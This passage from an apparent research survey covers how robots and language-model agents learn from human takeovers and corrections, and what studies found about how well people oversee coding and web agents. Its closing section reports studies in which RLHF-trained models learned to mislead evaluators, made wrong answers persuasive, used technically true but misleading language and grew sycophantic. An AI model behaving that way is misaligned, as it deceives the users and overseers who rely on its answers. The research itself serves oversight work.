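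In the example of the drifting car, this turns the seconds before the takeover into examples of what to avoid, so the car can learn that the middle of the road is better than the edge. But the researchers have to choose how many actions before the takeover to label as bad. If they label the last five and the car drifted for 15 before the person reacted, ten actions of drifting count as good driving. Labeling more actions would cover the whole drift, but would label good driving as bad whenever the person reacted quickly.

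RLIF, a method from Luo and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The step just before a takeover earns −1 and every other step earns 0, so the robot does best by never giving the person a reason to step in. Reinforcement learning also passes the penalty back to earlier steps, reducing it a little at each one, so nobody has to choose which stretch of steps to blame. With a typical reduction of 1 percent per step, an action 27 steps before the takeover still gets about three quarters of the penalty. The method therefore tolerates late takeovers better, but it spreads the blame almost evenly over good and bad actions, and the robot may need many runs to find out which ones mattered.

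A system can learn from a person's takeovers even if the person isn't good at the task. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to slam on the brakes, whereas one trained to avoid takeovers can learn to stay out of such situations. Their simulations with correctors of different skill levels support this. In one version, the simulated supervisor stepped in when it estimated that its own action was clearly better than the robot's, and in the other it stepped in at random.

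| Task | Corrector's own score | Learner's score, takeovers by judgement | Learner's score, random takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | about 90 | 88 | 43 |
| Pen | about 40 | 81 | 34 |
| Pen | about 10 | 64 | 28 |
| Walking | about 110 | 109 | 107 |
| Walking | about 70 | 100 | 76 |
| Walking | about 20 | 103 | 19 |
| Hopping | about 110 | 109 | 94 |
| Hopping | about 40 | 108 | 104 |
| Hopping | about 15 | 108 | 75 |

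When takeovers followed the supervisor's judgement, even the weakest correctors trained good walkers and hoppers, whereas learners that copied the same correctors had scored 12 and 25. Randomly timed takeovers made RLIF much worse at the pen task, and at walking with a weak corrector. They did surprisingly little harm to most of the hoppers, so those hoppers must have learned from something besides the timing, perhaps the demonstrations they started with.

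Luo and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the learner can fall short of the best policy:

shortfall ≤ min(judge's shortfall, corrector's shortfall) + δε/(1 − γ)

As in the earlier walking test, the judge is the policy that decides when to step in, and the corrector is the one that acts. The last term grows with δ, the amount of error the supervisor tolerates, and with ε, how often the learner departs from these two policies. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is larger when distant consequences count for more. The matching bound for DAgger includes only the corrector's shortfall, so good judgement can't make up for poor skill. The bound assumes that the supervisor would never interrupt their own way of doing the task.

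The method has also worked with a real supervisor. A robot arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, and succeeded every time after six rounds of training, which took about 20 minutes. It also learned to unfold a cloth, and succeeded 95 percent of the time after seven rounds.

Teegavarapu and colleagues had less success with RLIF. When four participants supervised two simulated tasks, RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed, while HG-DAgger made some progress. This may be partly because people tend to step in only after progress stalls, when the action that RLIF penalises most is often no worse than any other. The step limit was also low, and RLIF might have caught up with more training.

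### Asking people how late they were

A method could allow for lateness better if it knew how late each takeover was. People can't give this in milliseconds, but they often know afterwards whether they were slow. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* asks them to rate each takeover on a four-point scale:

1. The car had made a minor mistake, such as slowing down slightly.
2. It had made a serious mistake, such as one that would lead to a crash within ten steps.
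3. It was about to fail unless somebody acted immediately.
4. It had already crashed, or the person took over but couldn't save it.

The training method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), treats the rating as the amount of error the supervisor let build up before acting, which allows stretches of driving to be compared. Suppose the supervisor took over at level 3 in one stretch and, while at level 2, did not take over in a second. The first stretch must contain more error, because it exceeded the higher limit and the second stayed within the lower one. If the supervisor had been at level 4 during the second stretch, the comparison would be inconclusive, since someone that inattentive might have let worse driving pass.

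From many such comparisons, a neural network learns a cost *c*(*s*, *a*) for each action in each state. If *C*(*A*) is the total cost of all the actions in stretch *A*, the network's probability that *A* is worse than *B* is

P(*A* worse than *B*) = e<sup>*C*(*A*)</sup> / (e<sup>*C*(*A*)</sup> + e<sup>*C*(*B*)</sup>)

Training adjusts the costs until these probabilities fit the comparisons. This lets LfDI tell harmless actions from harmful ones in the long stretch before a late takeover. Harmless actions also appear in stretches where nobody stepped in, so giving them a high cost would make the probabilities fit other comparisons worse. Training instead assigns high costs to whatever distinguishes the stretches that came before a takeover.

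The comparisons alone don't determine the costs precisely enough, so the researchers also add random errors of known size to the expert's actions and train the network to give each altered action a cost equal to its error. The final policy copies the expert where an expert action exists and chooses low-cost actions everywhere else. It is therefore also trained for the seconds before a takeover, which HG-DAgger leaves out.

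Human experts supervised simulated cars in three kinds of traffic. On a busy four-lane highway, the car had to get as far as possible in 500 steps without crashing or leaving the road.

| Training method on the highway | Runs ending in failure | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| LfDI | 34% | 928 |
| LfDI without the extra unsupervised runs | 50% | 833 |
| LfDI with noisy lateness labels | 58% | 706 |
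| Learning from separate comparisons of driving | 83% | 513 |
| HG-DAgger | 85% | 510 |
| Spencer and colleagues' method | 100% | 130 |

The gap between 34 and 85 percent overstates what the lateness ratings contributed. LfDI also learned from extra runs that nobody supervised, in which every failure automatically counted as level 4. HG-DAgger can't use such runs because they contain no corrections to copy. Without these runs, LfDI failed 50 percent of the time, still far less often than HG-DAgger. Having people directly compare pairs of driving clips, with about as many comparisons as takeovers, helped much less.

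Spencer and colleagues' method drove faster than the others and crashed or left the road in every run. The researchers attribute this to late takeovers, which led the method to count dangerous driving as good. They had tried several lengths for the bad stretch before choosing a version that ignored the last 30 steps. But the method's assumption doesn't always fail so badly. At a roundabout, the method failed in 30 percent of runs, compared with 36 percent for HG-DAgger and 24 percent for LfDI. At an intersection, it failed in 44 percent of runs, compared with 45 percent for HG-DAgger and 40 percent for LfDI, and LfDI completed the turn no more often than HG-DAgger did.

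LfDI relies on people rating their own lateness honestly and fairly accurately. For each run, the researchers suggested how late the supervisor should be, and the supervisor later reported how late they had actually been. Using the suggested levels as noisy labels in place of the reports raised the failure rate from 34 to 58 percent, so inaccurate ratings make failures more common. Because the researchers suggested how late to be, some of the lateness was deliberate, although the supervisors were sometimes slow without trying to be. People may find it easier to rate a delay they planned than one caused by a lapse of attention.

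The scale may also mix up lateness with other problems. Someone who takes over early enough but steers badly and crashes would rate the takeover as level 4. LfDI assumes that everything the expert does after taking over is right, so it would also copy the bad steering.

### Treating a correction as a hint

Teegavarapu and colleagues designed Q-OIL after scoring people's corrections. The method assumes that corrections are often poor but usually point in a useful direction. The robot receives a small bonus for each step taken while a person is in control. This encourages it to try similar actions in similar places, and it then learns by trial and error whether they lead to success.

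A bonus like this could easily teach the robot to get into trouble. Reinforcement learning estimates how much reward will follow each action, and normally updates this estimate using the reward just received plus the estimate for the next step. If the bonus goes into that estimate, it spreads backwards to whatever the robot did just before the person took over, which is usually the fumbling that made them step in.

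Suppose success is worth 1, the bonus is 0.1 per step, and the person is in control for 20 steps. With γ at 0.99, the last fumbling step before the takeover could get credit for up to 1.8 in future bonuses. Getting stuck and being rescued would then score higher than completing the task.

Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two estimates:

Q<sub>task</sub>(*s*, *a*) ← *r* + γ Q<sub>task</sub>(*s′*, *a′*)

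Q<sub>hint</sub>(*s*, *a*) ← *r* + *b* + γ Q<sub>task</sub>(*s′*, *a′*)

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *s′* and *a′* are the next state and action, and *b* is the bonus, which is zero unless the person was in control. The policy chooses actions by Q<sub>hint</sub>, so the bonus makes it favor the person's actions. But both estimates take the value of the next step from Q<sub>task</sub>, which never includes a bonus. In the example, the person's actions are each worth an extra 0.1, and the fumbling step gets nothing extra. The policy also copies corrections to a small extent, which guides it early in training.

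Teegavarapu and colleagues tested the idea in a simple grid world. With one estimate, the bonus spread to all the squares the robot had visited, and the robot got stuck before reaching the goal. With two estimates, the robot found an efficient route. In simulated robot tasks, Q-OIL worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while the version with one estimate did worse as the bonus grew.

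As the robot improves and people intervene less often, steps with a bonus make up a shrinking share of the stored data. Teegavarapu and colleagues argue that the bonus therefore leaves no lasting bias. That is true only in the long run, because the old corrections stay in storage with their bonuses and take a lot of later experience to outweigh.

With the four human supervisors, Q-OIL had higher success rates than all the other methods and needed fewer interventions. On a physical arm with one supervisor, it learned to put a pen in a bowl, unbutton a shirt and insert a peg. Its success rates were 10 to 50 percent higher than those of the alternatives, and it needed almost 30 percent less human effort.

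The researchers then used Q-OIL to improve a large pretrained model on two tasks for a two-armed robot. In bag assembly, the robot had to pick up a bottle, stretch open the side pocket of a backpack and push the bottle in. In the pouring task, it had to take a test tube of coffee beans from a rack and empty at least half of them into a beaker. The comparison method, BC+RL, also combined copying with reinforcement learning but had no bonus.

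| | BC+RL | Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|
| Bag assembly, full task completed | 0% of 30 attempts | 50% of 30 attempts |
| Bag assembly, steps under human control in training | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Pouring, full task completed | 30% of 10 attempts | 70% of 10 attempts |
| Pouring, steps under human control in training | 23.8% | 10.7% |

Both methods got much better at the first part of each task, so the difference between them is in the harder second part. The result for bag assembly is too large to be luck in the test attempts, but it seems to come from a single training run per method, and another run might have gone differently. The difference between seven and three successes in ten attempts could easily be chance.

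Q-OIL needs a reliable signal of success, because the robot eventually learns from the task reward to ignore a bad hint. If the success detector is wrong, the robot may keep following hints that lead to failure. HG-DAgger and LfDI don't need such a signal, which is useful for tasks where success is hard for a machine to detect.

### Stepping in before the error

The methods described so far repair the data after a person has corrected a robot in trouble. Some designs are meant to bring the person in earlier, when the situation is easier to correct.

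One way to allow for imperfect corrections is for the robot to ask for help when its uncertainty is high. Kelly and colleagues measured a policy's uncertainty by training several networks on the same task and checking how much their choices of next action differed. They recorded the uncertainty at each human takeover and used the average of the last quarter of these values as a threshold. In simulation, a car that started in states above the threshold had 12 times as many collisions per metre as one that started below it, and left the road 20 times as often. They used the threshold only to assess the trained policy, but suggest that a car could also use it to determine when to switch to a more cautious controller.

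The threshold depends on when the supervisor steps in, though. Someone who steps in late probably does so when measured doubt is already high, which sets the threshold too high. In Kelly and colleagues' maps of the road, a fairly small increase in the threshold was enough to mark dangerous places as safe. Several networks can also produce the same wrong action, and the robot then fails without warning.

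Spencer and colleagues object to letting the robot decide moment to moment who is in control, because people find it burdensome to supply isolated actions on demand and the switching can make the robot's movements unstable. This is a good argument against frequent brief requests, but it applies less to an occasional request with several seconds' notice, which worked well in Pipkorn's driving experiments.

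Another way, used in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025), is to show the person the robot's predicted path so they can decide whether to take over before the robot follows it. During a takeover, the method records that the person's action was better than the robot's, and applies this judgement to the states the robot would have reached next if it had carried on. One correction can therefore teach the robot about several states that nobody had to visit. This assumes that the same action would still be right a few steps later, which is reasonable for a car that is starting to drift, but less so for states further ahead, where a gentle turn may no longer be enough.

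*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a physical robot arm with a system called PHIL. The operator wears a headset that shows the gripper's planned path in the space around the robot. The path covers the next 1.5 seconds and updates every half second, even while the operator is in control, so they can hand back control once the robot's plan looks right. PHIL stores each plan the operator rejected together with what they did instead from the same position, and trains the policy to prefer the operator's version.

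PHIL differs from HG-DAgger both in when people step in and in how the policy learns. To separate these effects, Jiang and colleagues tested the combinations on four tasks, using five runs with corrections each time. These are the success rates in 25 attempts:

| Corrections and training | Banana | Towel | Carrot | Lemon | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preview, copying | 56% | 48% | 24% | 20% | 37% |
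| Preview, copying | 56% | 40% | 28% | 36% | 40% |
| Mixture, copying | 60% | 52% | 36% | 60% | 52% |
| No preview, preference | 48% | 36% | 24% | 16% | 31% |
| Preview, preference | 56% | 68% | 52% | 40% | 54% |
| Mixture, preference | 16% | 20% | 0% | 12% | 12% |

Early corrections alone made little difference to a policy that copied them, but combining them with preference training produced a clear gain. Copying a mixture of two runs with a preview and three without did almost as well, at 52 percent against 54. A robot will still make mistakes sometimes, and it may need some examples of how to recover. It is unclear why preference training did so badly on the same mixture, but a method that fails when somebody steps in late would be risky outside the laboratory.

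Early corrections had a clearer effect on how the robot behaved. Policies that copied corrections given without a preview often made recovery movements when nothing had gone wrong. The car that learns to swerve from its driver's rescues has the same problem. Jiang and colleagues counted 214 unneeded recovery movements in 120 successful runs by these policies, compared with 21 in 120 runs by policies that copied early corrections, so better timing removed about nine tenths of them.

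A third approach is to record recoveries while the person demonstrates the task. In a method called DART, the computer adds small random errors to the person's commands, and the person corrects for them. The recordings then show recoveries from slightly wrong positions, but the person never has to take over because they are in control throughout. Spencer and colleagues mention adding noise as an alternative to asking people to label everything the robot does. DART also provides the spread-out demonstrations that Simchowitz and colleagues' theory calls for. It works best if the random errors resemble the ones the robot will make, and small disturbances won't prepare the robot for a serious mistake such as picking up the wrong object.

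### Controls that follow the robot

Even a well-timed takeover can begin badly if the controls don't match the robot's position. Wu and colleagues avoid this in RoboCopilot with control arms that move with the robot until the operator takes over. The robot then follows the control arms, and motors in the arms reproduce the forces on the robot at reduced strength, so the operator can feel when it touches something.

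In one experiment, the robot had to pick up metal beams and put them in a bin. In another, it also had to drive to the bin. The researchers started each experiment with 10 or 12 demonstrations, then added either more demonstrations or the same number of runs with corrections.

| Task | Recorded runs | Demonstrations only | With corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking | 24 | 61.1% | 72.2% |
| Picking | 36 | 66.7% | 77.7% |
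| Transport | 15 | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| Transport | 20 | 58.3% | 91.7% |

In a longer task in a toy kitchen, the robot had to open a cabinet, take out a tomato, put it in a pot and turn on the stove. After 45 demonstrations, it never completed the whole sequence. After 45 runs that included corrections, it succeeded 30 percent of the time, and people had controlled the robot for fewer than half as many steps.

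This is the opposite of what Laskey and colleagues found in 2016, when robots learned less from labelled recordings than from extra demonstrations. Wu and colleagues' operators controlled the robot directly and could feel what it was doing, which probably improved their corrections. But nobody tested the same tasks with a joystick, so we can't tell how much the control arms contributed. The operators also noticed which starting positions gave the policy trouble and set up more runs from them. If the demonstrators had known where the policy was weak, they might have closed some of the gap.

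### Large robot models trained partly on corrections

The strongest evidence against pessimism about human corrections is that large robot models have learned from them successfully. Most of these are vision-language-action models, which produce movements from camera images and a written instruction. They have usually already been trained on many robots and tasks, so people only have to correct the models' remaining mistakes.

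Jiang and colleagues' tests with one such model, X-VLA, show what corrections added. They trained it on 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations of a task, and then in some cases on five runs with corrections. Averaged over three tasks and the three amounts of data, the model succeeded in about 32 percent of attempts without corrections, 58 percent after copying corrections given without a preview, and 77 percent with PHIL. Their figures also allow a comparison with extra demonstrations:

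| Training data for X-VLA | Towel | Carrot | Lemon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 demonstrations | 32% | 40% | 0% |
| 30 demonstrations | 60% | 56% | 0% |
| 10 demonstrations and 5 runs with corrections, copied | 32% | 56% | 68% |
| 10 demonstrations and 5 runs with corrections, PHIL | 64% | 56% | 92% |

In the lemon task, the robot had to open a drawer, put a lemon inside and close the drawer. After 20 extra demonstrations, it failed all 25 attempts, but five runs with corrections raised its success rate to 68 percent. The robot simply copied those corrections, so they can't have been very bad. In the towel task, copying corrections didn't help, while extra demonstrations helped a lot, so the benefit depends on the task. Corrections are probably most valuable when a robot keeps failing at one step.

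The most impressive results come from the company Physical Intelligence. Its paper *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption, and assembled boxes for use in a factory. On some of the hardest tasks, the training method more than doubled the number the robot completed in a given time and roughly halved its failure rate.

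In RECAP, a robot attempts a task while a person watches and takes over if necessary, as in HG-DAgger. People also record whether each attempt succeeded. A second model learns from these outcomes to predict how far the robot is from finishing. RECAP uses the predictions to estimate whether each action brought the robot closer to success than expected. The model that controls the robot then trains on all the data, good and bad, with an extra input that indicates whether each action was an improvement. When the robot is working, the model gets the "improvement" input, so it produces the kind of action that had that label in training.

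This allows the robot to learn from clumsy runs without copying the clumsiness, and to become faster and more reliable than the people who operated it. But the main gains come from corrections, the robot's own practice and the success ratings together. Amin and colleagues also treat corrections as optional in each round of data collection, so these gains don't show how much the corrections contributed. The results for *ROVE*'s humanoid have the same limitation.

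These successes don't contradict the low scores that people's corrections received in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study. A correction can be much slower than the best action and still be the only example of how to get a bottle into a stretched pocket. Most of the tasks also suited human correctors because the robot could wait or try again, so a correction that came two seconds late could usually still help.

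## Human correction of language models and software agents

Delay usually does even less harm in work on a computer than in work with a robot. A software agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files, running programs or clicking through websites. The person overseeing it can usually pause it, reread what it did and take an hour to decide. The person also doesn't need any skill at steering, because they make corrections by typing a sentence or changing a line of code.

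An agent's state is harder to take in than a driving situation. A driver who looks up can see most of what matters through the windscreen. An agent's state includes the files it has changed, the pages it has read and an assumption it made forty steps ago, and the person overseeing it did none of this work. Some actions, such as sending a payment or deleting a database, can't be undone, so the person still has limited time to intervene before they happen.

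Corrections in words also depend on the agent following them. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) tested automatic advice given to coding agents mid-task. In nearly all cases where advice turned a success into a failure, the advice was correct but the agent didn't manage to follow it. A human supervisor's good advice could fail in the same way.

### When people step in

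*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions that developers agreed to share. In the sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code, users interrupted the agent in 4.5 percent of turns, where a turn is everything the agent does in response to one message. In about 46 percent of turns, they objected after the agent had finished. Most corrections therefore came after the agent had finished, partly because turns often leave little time to interrupt. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds, though one in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more.

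A user may object even when the agent hasn't made a mistake. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 11,579 sessions, which found that developers rarely specified the whole task at the start and refined their requests as they went. A training method that counted every objection as a correction would penalise the agent for not guessing what the user hadn't yet decided they wanted.

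Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, asked 17 experienced developers how they oversee coding agents. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They put more effort into setting limits and agreeing on a plan beforehand, and into reviewing the result. One developer said that redirecting an agent mid-task doesn't get it back on track, so they stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. This leaves a record of the failed run and a better instruction, but no example of how to recover from the failure.

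Reviewing an agent's code is hard work because the developers didn't write it, and each fix by the agent may require another full review. So they take shortcuts. Some check the agent's plan and assume the agent followed it. Others rely on passing tests, skim the changes, or trust the agent when they don't know the programming language. One developer still read and approved every line for serious projects.

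The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, which makes live monitoring less necessary. People who give an agent a day's work may behave differently.

Baumann and colleagues' data suggest that frequent objections don't guarantee careful review. Users objected about as often when the agent wrote practically all the code as when they wrote some of it themselves. But an automatic scanner found 0.47 new security problems per 1,000 lines in agent-written code, compared with 0.15 in jointly written code. The projects may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that users were less careful.

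### An experiment with silent defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people catch an agent's errors when the researchers know what the errors are. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each used a coding agent for six short tasks. The agent's first solution was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect and passed the checks.

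Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The researchers told them that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants couldn't move on until the checks passed, so they had to deal with the visible failures, but they could hand in a silent defect without noticing it.

They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In one task, the program had to add up a member's charges, but it ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Running the supplied example again wouldn't reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. The researchers traced how far participants got with each silent defect:

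| Stage | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| All silent defects | 71 |
| Participant did more than run the supplied checks | 65 |
| Participant examined a risk relevant to the task | 40 |
| Participant produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| Participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through all these stages. The biggest loss came from untargeted checks, such as asking the agent to check its own code. Once people had recognised a defect, they usually fixed it, whereas people in the robot studies often saw that something was wrong but corrected it poorly. The functions in this study were short, though, and a defect spread over a large program would be harder to repair.

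Confidence was a poor guide to whether people had found the defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they left a silent defect in place. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, but some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Success rates varied more by defect than by programming skill, from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another, so the overall rate of 39 percent is weak evidence of how often people would fix other kinds of error.

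Participants fixed 28 percent of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51 percent in the last three. Between the two sets, they saw how well their first solutions had worked, and one participant said this made them suspect a trap. People seldom get such prompt feedback about missed errors in everyday work, so 28 percent may be closer to the usual rate.

A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

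The experiment doesn't show whether people would have done better with their own code. One developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews said they could review their own code much faster than somebody else's. Researchers could test this by planting the same defect in participants' own code and in an agent's code.

### Finding an error in a long record

Computer-use agents work through a browser or desktop and often leave a record of screenshots and explanations. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people find errors in these records. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

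In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six cases the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find one. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the right answer.

The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished task. People spotted 39 percent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent with a text that linked to screenshots, and 65 percent with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each type of summary was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

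In the third study, the researchers compared the original display with one that combined the checklist and the full record. Each participant judged four answers with each display, two right and two wrong.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time per answer | 233 s | 221 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

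The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that people rejected with the original display but accepted with the new one. The new display also made people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. The researchers prepared the checklists by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick even if the agent wrongly reported meeting it. A checklist based on an independent check might have worked better.

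Some tasks have no fixed right answer to check against. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and participants disagreed about whether to use the average, the highest or the weekend price. People also changed their goals as they saw results. DAgger's π\*(*s*) assumes the expert has one answer for each state, but here the answer can depend on a preference the person forms while watching the agent.

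Errors can also begin long before anyone sees them. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to annotate the full records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The first fault typically came 18 percent of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and a visible symptom was 67 percent of the run. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure.

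Human labellers had earlier marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs. In 37 of these, the language model placed the first fault before that step. The labellers may still have been right, because they were looking for the step whose correction would have prevented the failure, which can come after the first fault. Training an agent on a correction at the later step may teach it to recover from a false assumption but not to avoid making one, a limitation shared by late takeovers in a car.

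### Errors that agents fix by themselves

Many agent errors don't need a human correction. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) compiled ReInBench, a collection of 1,259 agent runs containing 1,403 errors. The agents corrected 725 of these without help. In one run, an agent looking for a flight typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar. It noticed the mistake at the next step and reopened the airline's site three steps later.

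Two language models marked the errors independently, and three researchers checked every annotation. By the end of their runs, the agents had fixed 54.8 percent of errors in desktop and browser tasks and 32.8 percent in a second set of web tasks. The typical recovery took two steps in the first set and three in the second, but the slowest took 78.

Recovery also depended on the model. On desktop and browser tasks where all three models made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 43.8 percent of its errors, Kimi K2.5 fixed 52.7 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 64.4 percent. Newer, stronger models now exist and may well recover more often.

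A simple calculation shows when waiting makes sense. Let *p* be the chance that the agent recovers, *c* the cost of a correction, and *d* the extra damage if the person waits and the agent doesn't recover. Correcting at once costs *c*. Waiting costs nothing if the agent recovers and *c* + *d* if it doesn't, so waiting is cheaper on average when

(1 − *p*)(*c* + *d*) < *c*, or *d* < *cp*/(1 − *p*)

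With *p* at 0.548, waiting is worthwhile as long as the extra damage is less than about 1.2 times the effort of a correction. With *p* at 0.328, the limit is about half that effort. The damage from a wrong click on a search page is well below either limit, while the damage from a payment to the wrong person may be far above both. The calculation ignores the effort of watching the agent in the meantime.

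Averages like these are also too crude to predict whether an agent will recover from a particular error. Duan and colleagues trained a program to make that prediction at the moment of the error. Depending on the model, it identified between 59 and 75 percent of the errors the agent didn't fix. About three in ten of its warnings were about errors the agent did fix. Nobody intervened in these runs, so the study doesn't show whether acting on the warnings would have led to more completed tasks.

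Agents can fix their errors and still fail the task. They completed 60.0 percent of the runs in which they fixed all their errors, 18.0 percent of those in which they fixed some, and 20.6 percent of those in which they fixed none. These differences partly reflect task difficulty, since agents are more likely both to fix their errors and to finish when a task is easy.

An unnecessary correction would look the same as a necessary one in the training data. Suppose the agent types the airport into the address bar, and a person immediately stops it and fills in the correct field. The recording would show an error and a human correction, but not that the agent would have recovered by itself four steps later. Training the agent to copy the correction would do little harm, because the person's action was right. But the data would lack an example of how the agent recovers by itself, and would make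 it look more dependent on help than it was.

Methods that learn from the takeover itself could do more damage. If the agent opens the wrong menu while exploring an unfamiliar website and the person steps in, a method like RLIF penalises the step before the interruption. After many such cases, the agent may learn to avoid exploring.

Researchers could test whether a software agent needed a correction by copying its environment at the moment of the intervention and letting the agent continue in the copy without help. If it recovered, they would label the correction as unnecessary. This isn't possible with a car on the road, and it would be harder on a live website. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) uses a related idea to train a monitor for coding agents. The labels draw on what happened later in the run, and the monitor learns to let the agent continue when there is too little evidence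 that stepping in would help it complete the task.

### Ratings of a model's own answers

Many language models learn from ratings as well as corrections. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's responses, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and the first model then learns to produce responses that the second scores highly. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls these steps data collection, reward modelling and policy optimisation.

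Ratings of the model's newest responses are on-policy, as are labels on the states a car has just reached while learning to drive, because both apply to what the current system does. Training changes what the model writes, so old ratings may not cover a kind of answer it has only recently begun to give. New ratings do cover it, provided that people can judge it correctly.

Training a model for human approval can make people less likely to catch its errors. Suppose a model gets 100 difficult questions wrong, with 10 persuasive answers and 90 plainly weak ones. If raters approve 85 percent of the persuasive answers and 20 percent of the weak ones, they approve 26.5 percent of the wrong answers overall. If the model can't find the right answers, it can still gain approval by making all its wrong answers persuasive. Raters would then approve 85 percent of them, even though their judgment hadn't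 got worse.

In the DAgger bound with wrong labels, *h* was a fixed error rate. Here *h* depends on the policy, and training pushes the policy towards responses where *h* is high. Collecting more ratings from the same people wouldn't solve this, because they would make the same mistakes about the new responses.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) summarises an early example from Wen and colleagues (2024), in which models trained with human feedback learned to mislead their evaluators, although nobody had trained them to do so. Wen and colleagues called this U-Sophistry, to distinguish it from sophistry that researchers train into a model on purpose. A detector trained on deliberate sophistry didn't work on U-Sophistry.

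*Machine Bullshit* (2025) tested a model before and after RLHF. After training, more than 80 percent of its responses got the top rating, an increase of 48 percent. In a marketplace test, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and technically true but misleading statements. Satisfaction and misleading language rose together, but this is less direct evidence that people became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

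*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites work by Shapira and Benade showing that training on people's preferences can increase or decrease sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users despite evidence that they are wrong. The direction depends on the bias in the comparisons people made.

Sometimes people's judgments are reasonable, but a preference model learns the wrong pattern from them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined features such as length, structure and jargon that can make an answer look better than it is. These features correlated at +0.36 with the choices of trained preference models but at −0.12 with human choices.

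One possible remedy is to tell the model how reliable each judgment is. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) labels the evaluator's strictness during training, then asks the model for the behaviour that a strict evaluator would reward. The rate at which the model wrongly agreed with users fell from 47.9 to 21.6 percent on average. With shuffled labels it stayed at 47.6 percent, so the improvement depended on accurate labels. The model learned to use the labels in only six of nine training runs. LfDI similarly depends on supervisors knowing how late they were.

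### Training on corrections made partway through a task

Companies that offer coding agents see many human corrections, but there is little public evidence on what agents learn from them. Most published work either predicts when people will step in or uses another model in place of people.

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 400 web tasks that 20 people carried out with an agent. The participants could pause the agent and take over at any step. They did so to correct errors, to express a preference they hadn't mentioned, or to help the agent with things like drop-down menus. Some stepped in briefly and handed control back, while others waited until late in the task and then finished it themselves.

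The researchers trained models to predict each intervention. Their best model was right at 85.3 percent of steps, the same as a rule that always predicted no intervention. The trained model scored 0.30 on a measure that combines precision and recall for interventions, compared with 0.29 for Gemini 2.5 Pro without special training. People's decisions to step in seem about as hard to predict here as they were with robots.

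Guo and colleagues then used the predictions to decide when a web agent should ask for help. Users rated this agent 36.8 percent higher than an earlier version. The comparison involved 16 people, 12 of whom had never used the earlier version, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The agent had learned when to ask for help, but not to copy what people did when they took over. The researchers didn't assess whether those actions were better than the agent's.

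In other projects, a model writes the corrections. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) has a model replace a decisive error in an agent's run with a minimally changed step in the agent's style. A separate check rejects corrections that reveal information the agent couldn't have had. People's corrections often contain such information, because users know things about the task that never appeared on the screen.

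*InT* (2026), in which a model proposes corrections to its own reasoning, examines which part of a corrected run to train on. If training leaves out the steps before the correction, the model may later start the same problem differently and make other errors, for which it has no corrections. As with the drifting car, training changes which states the system reaches.

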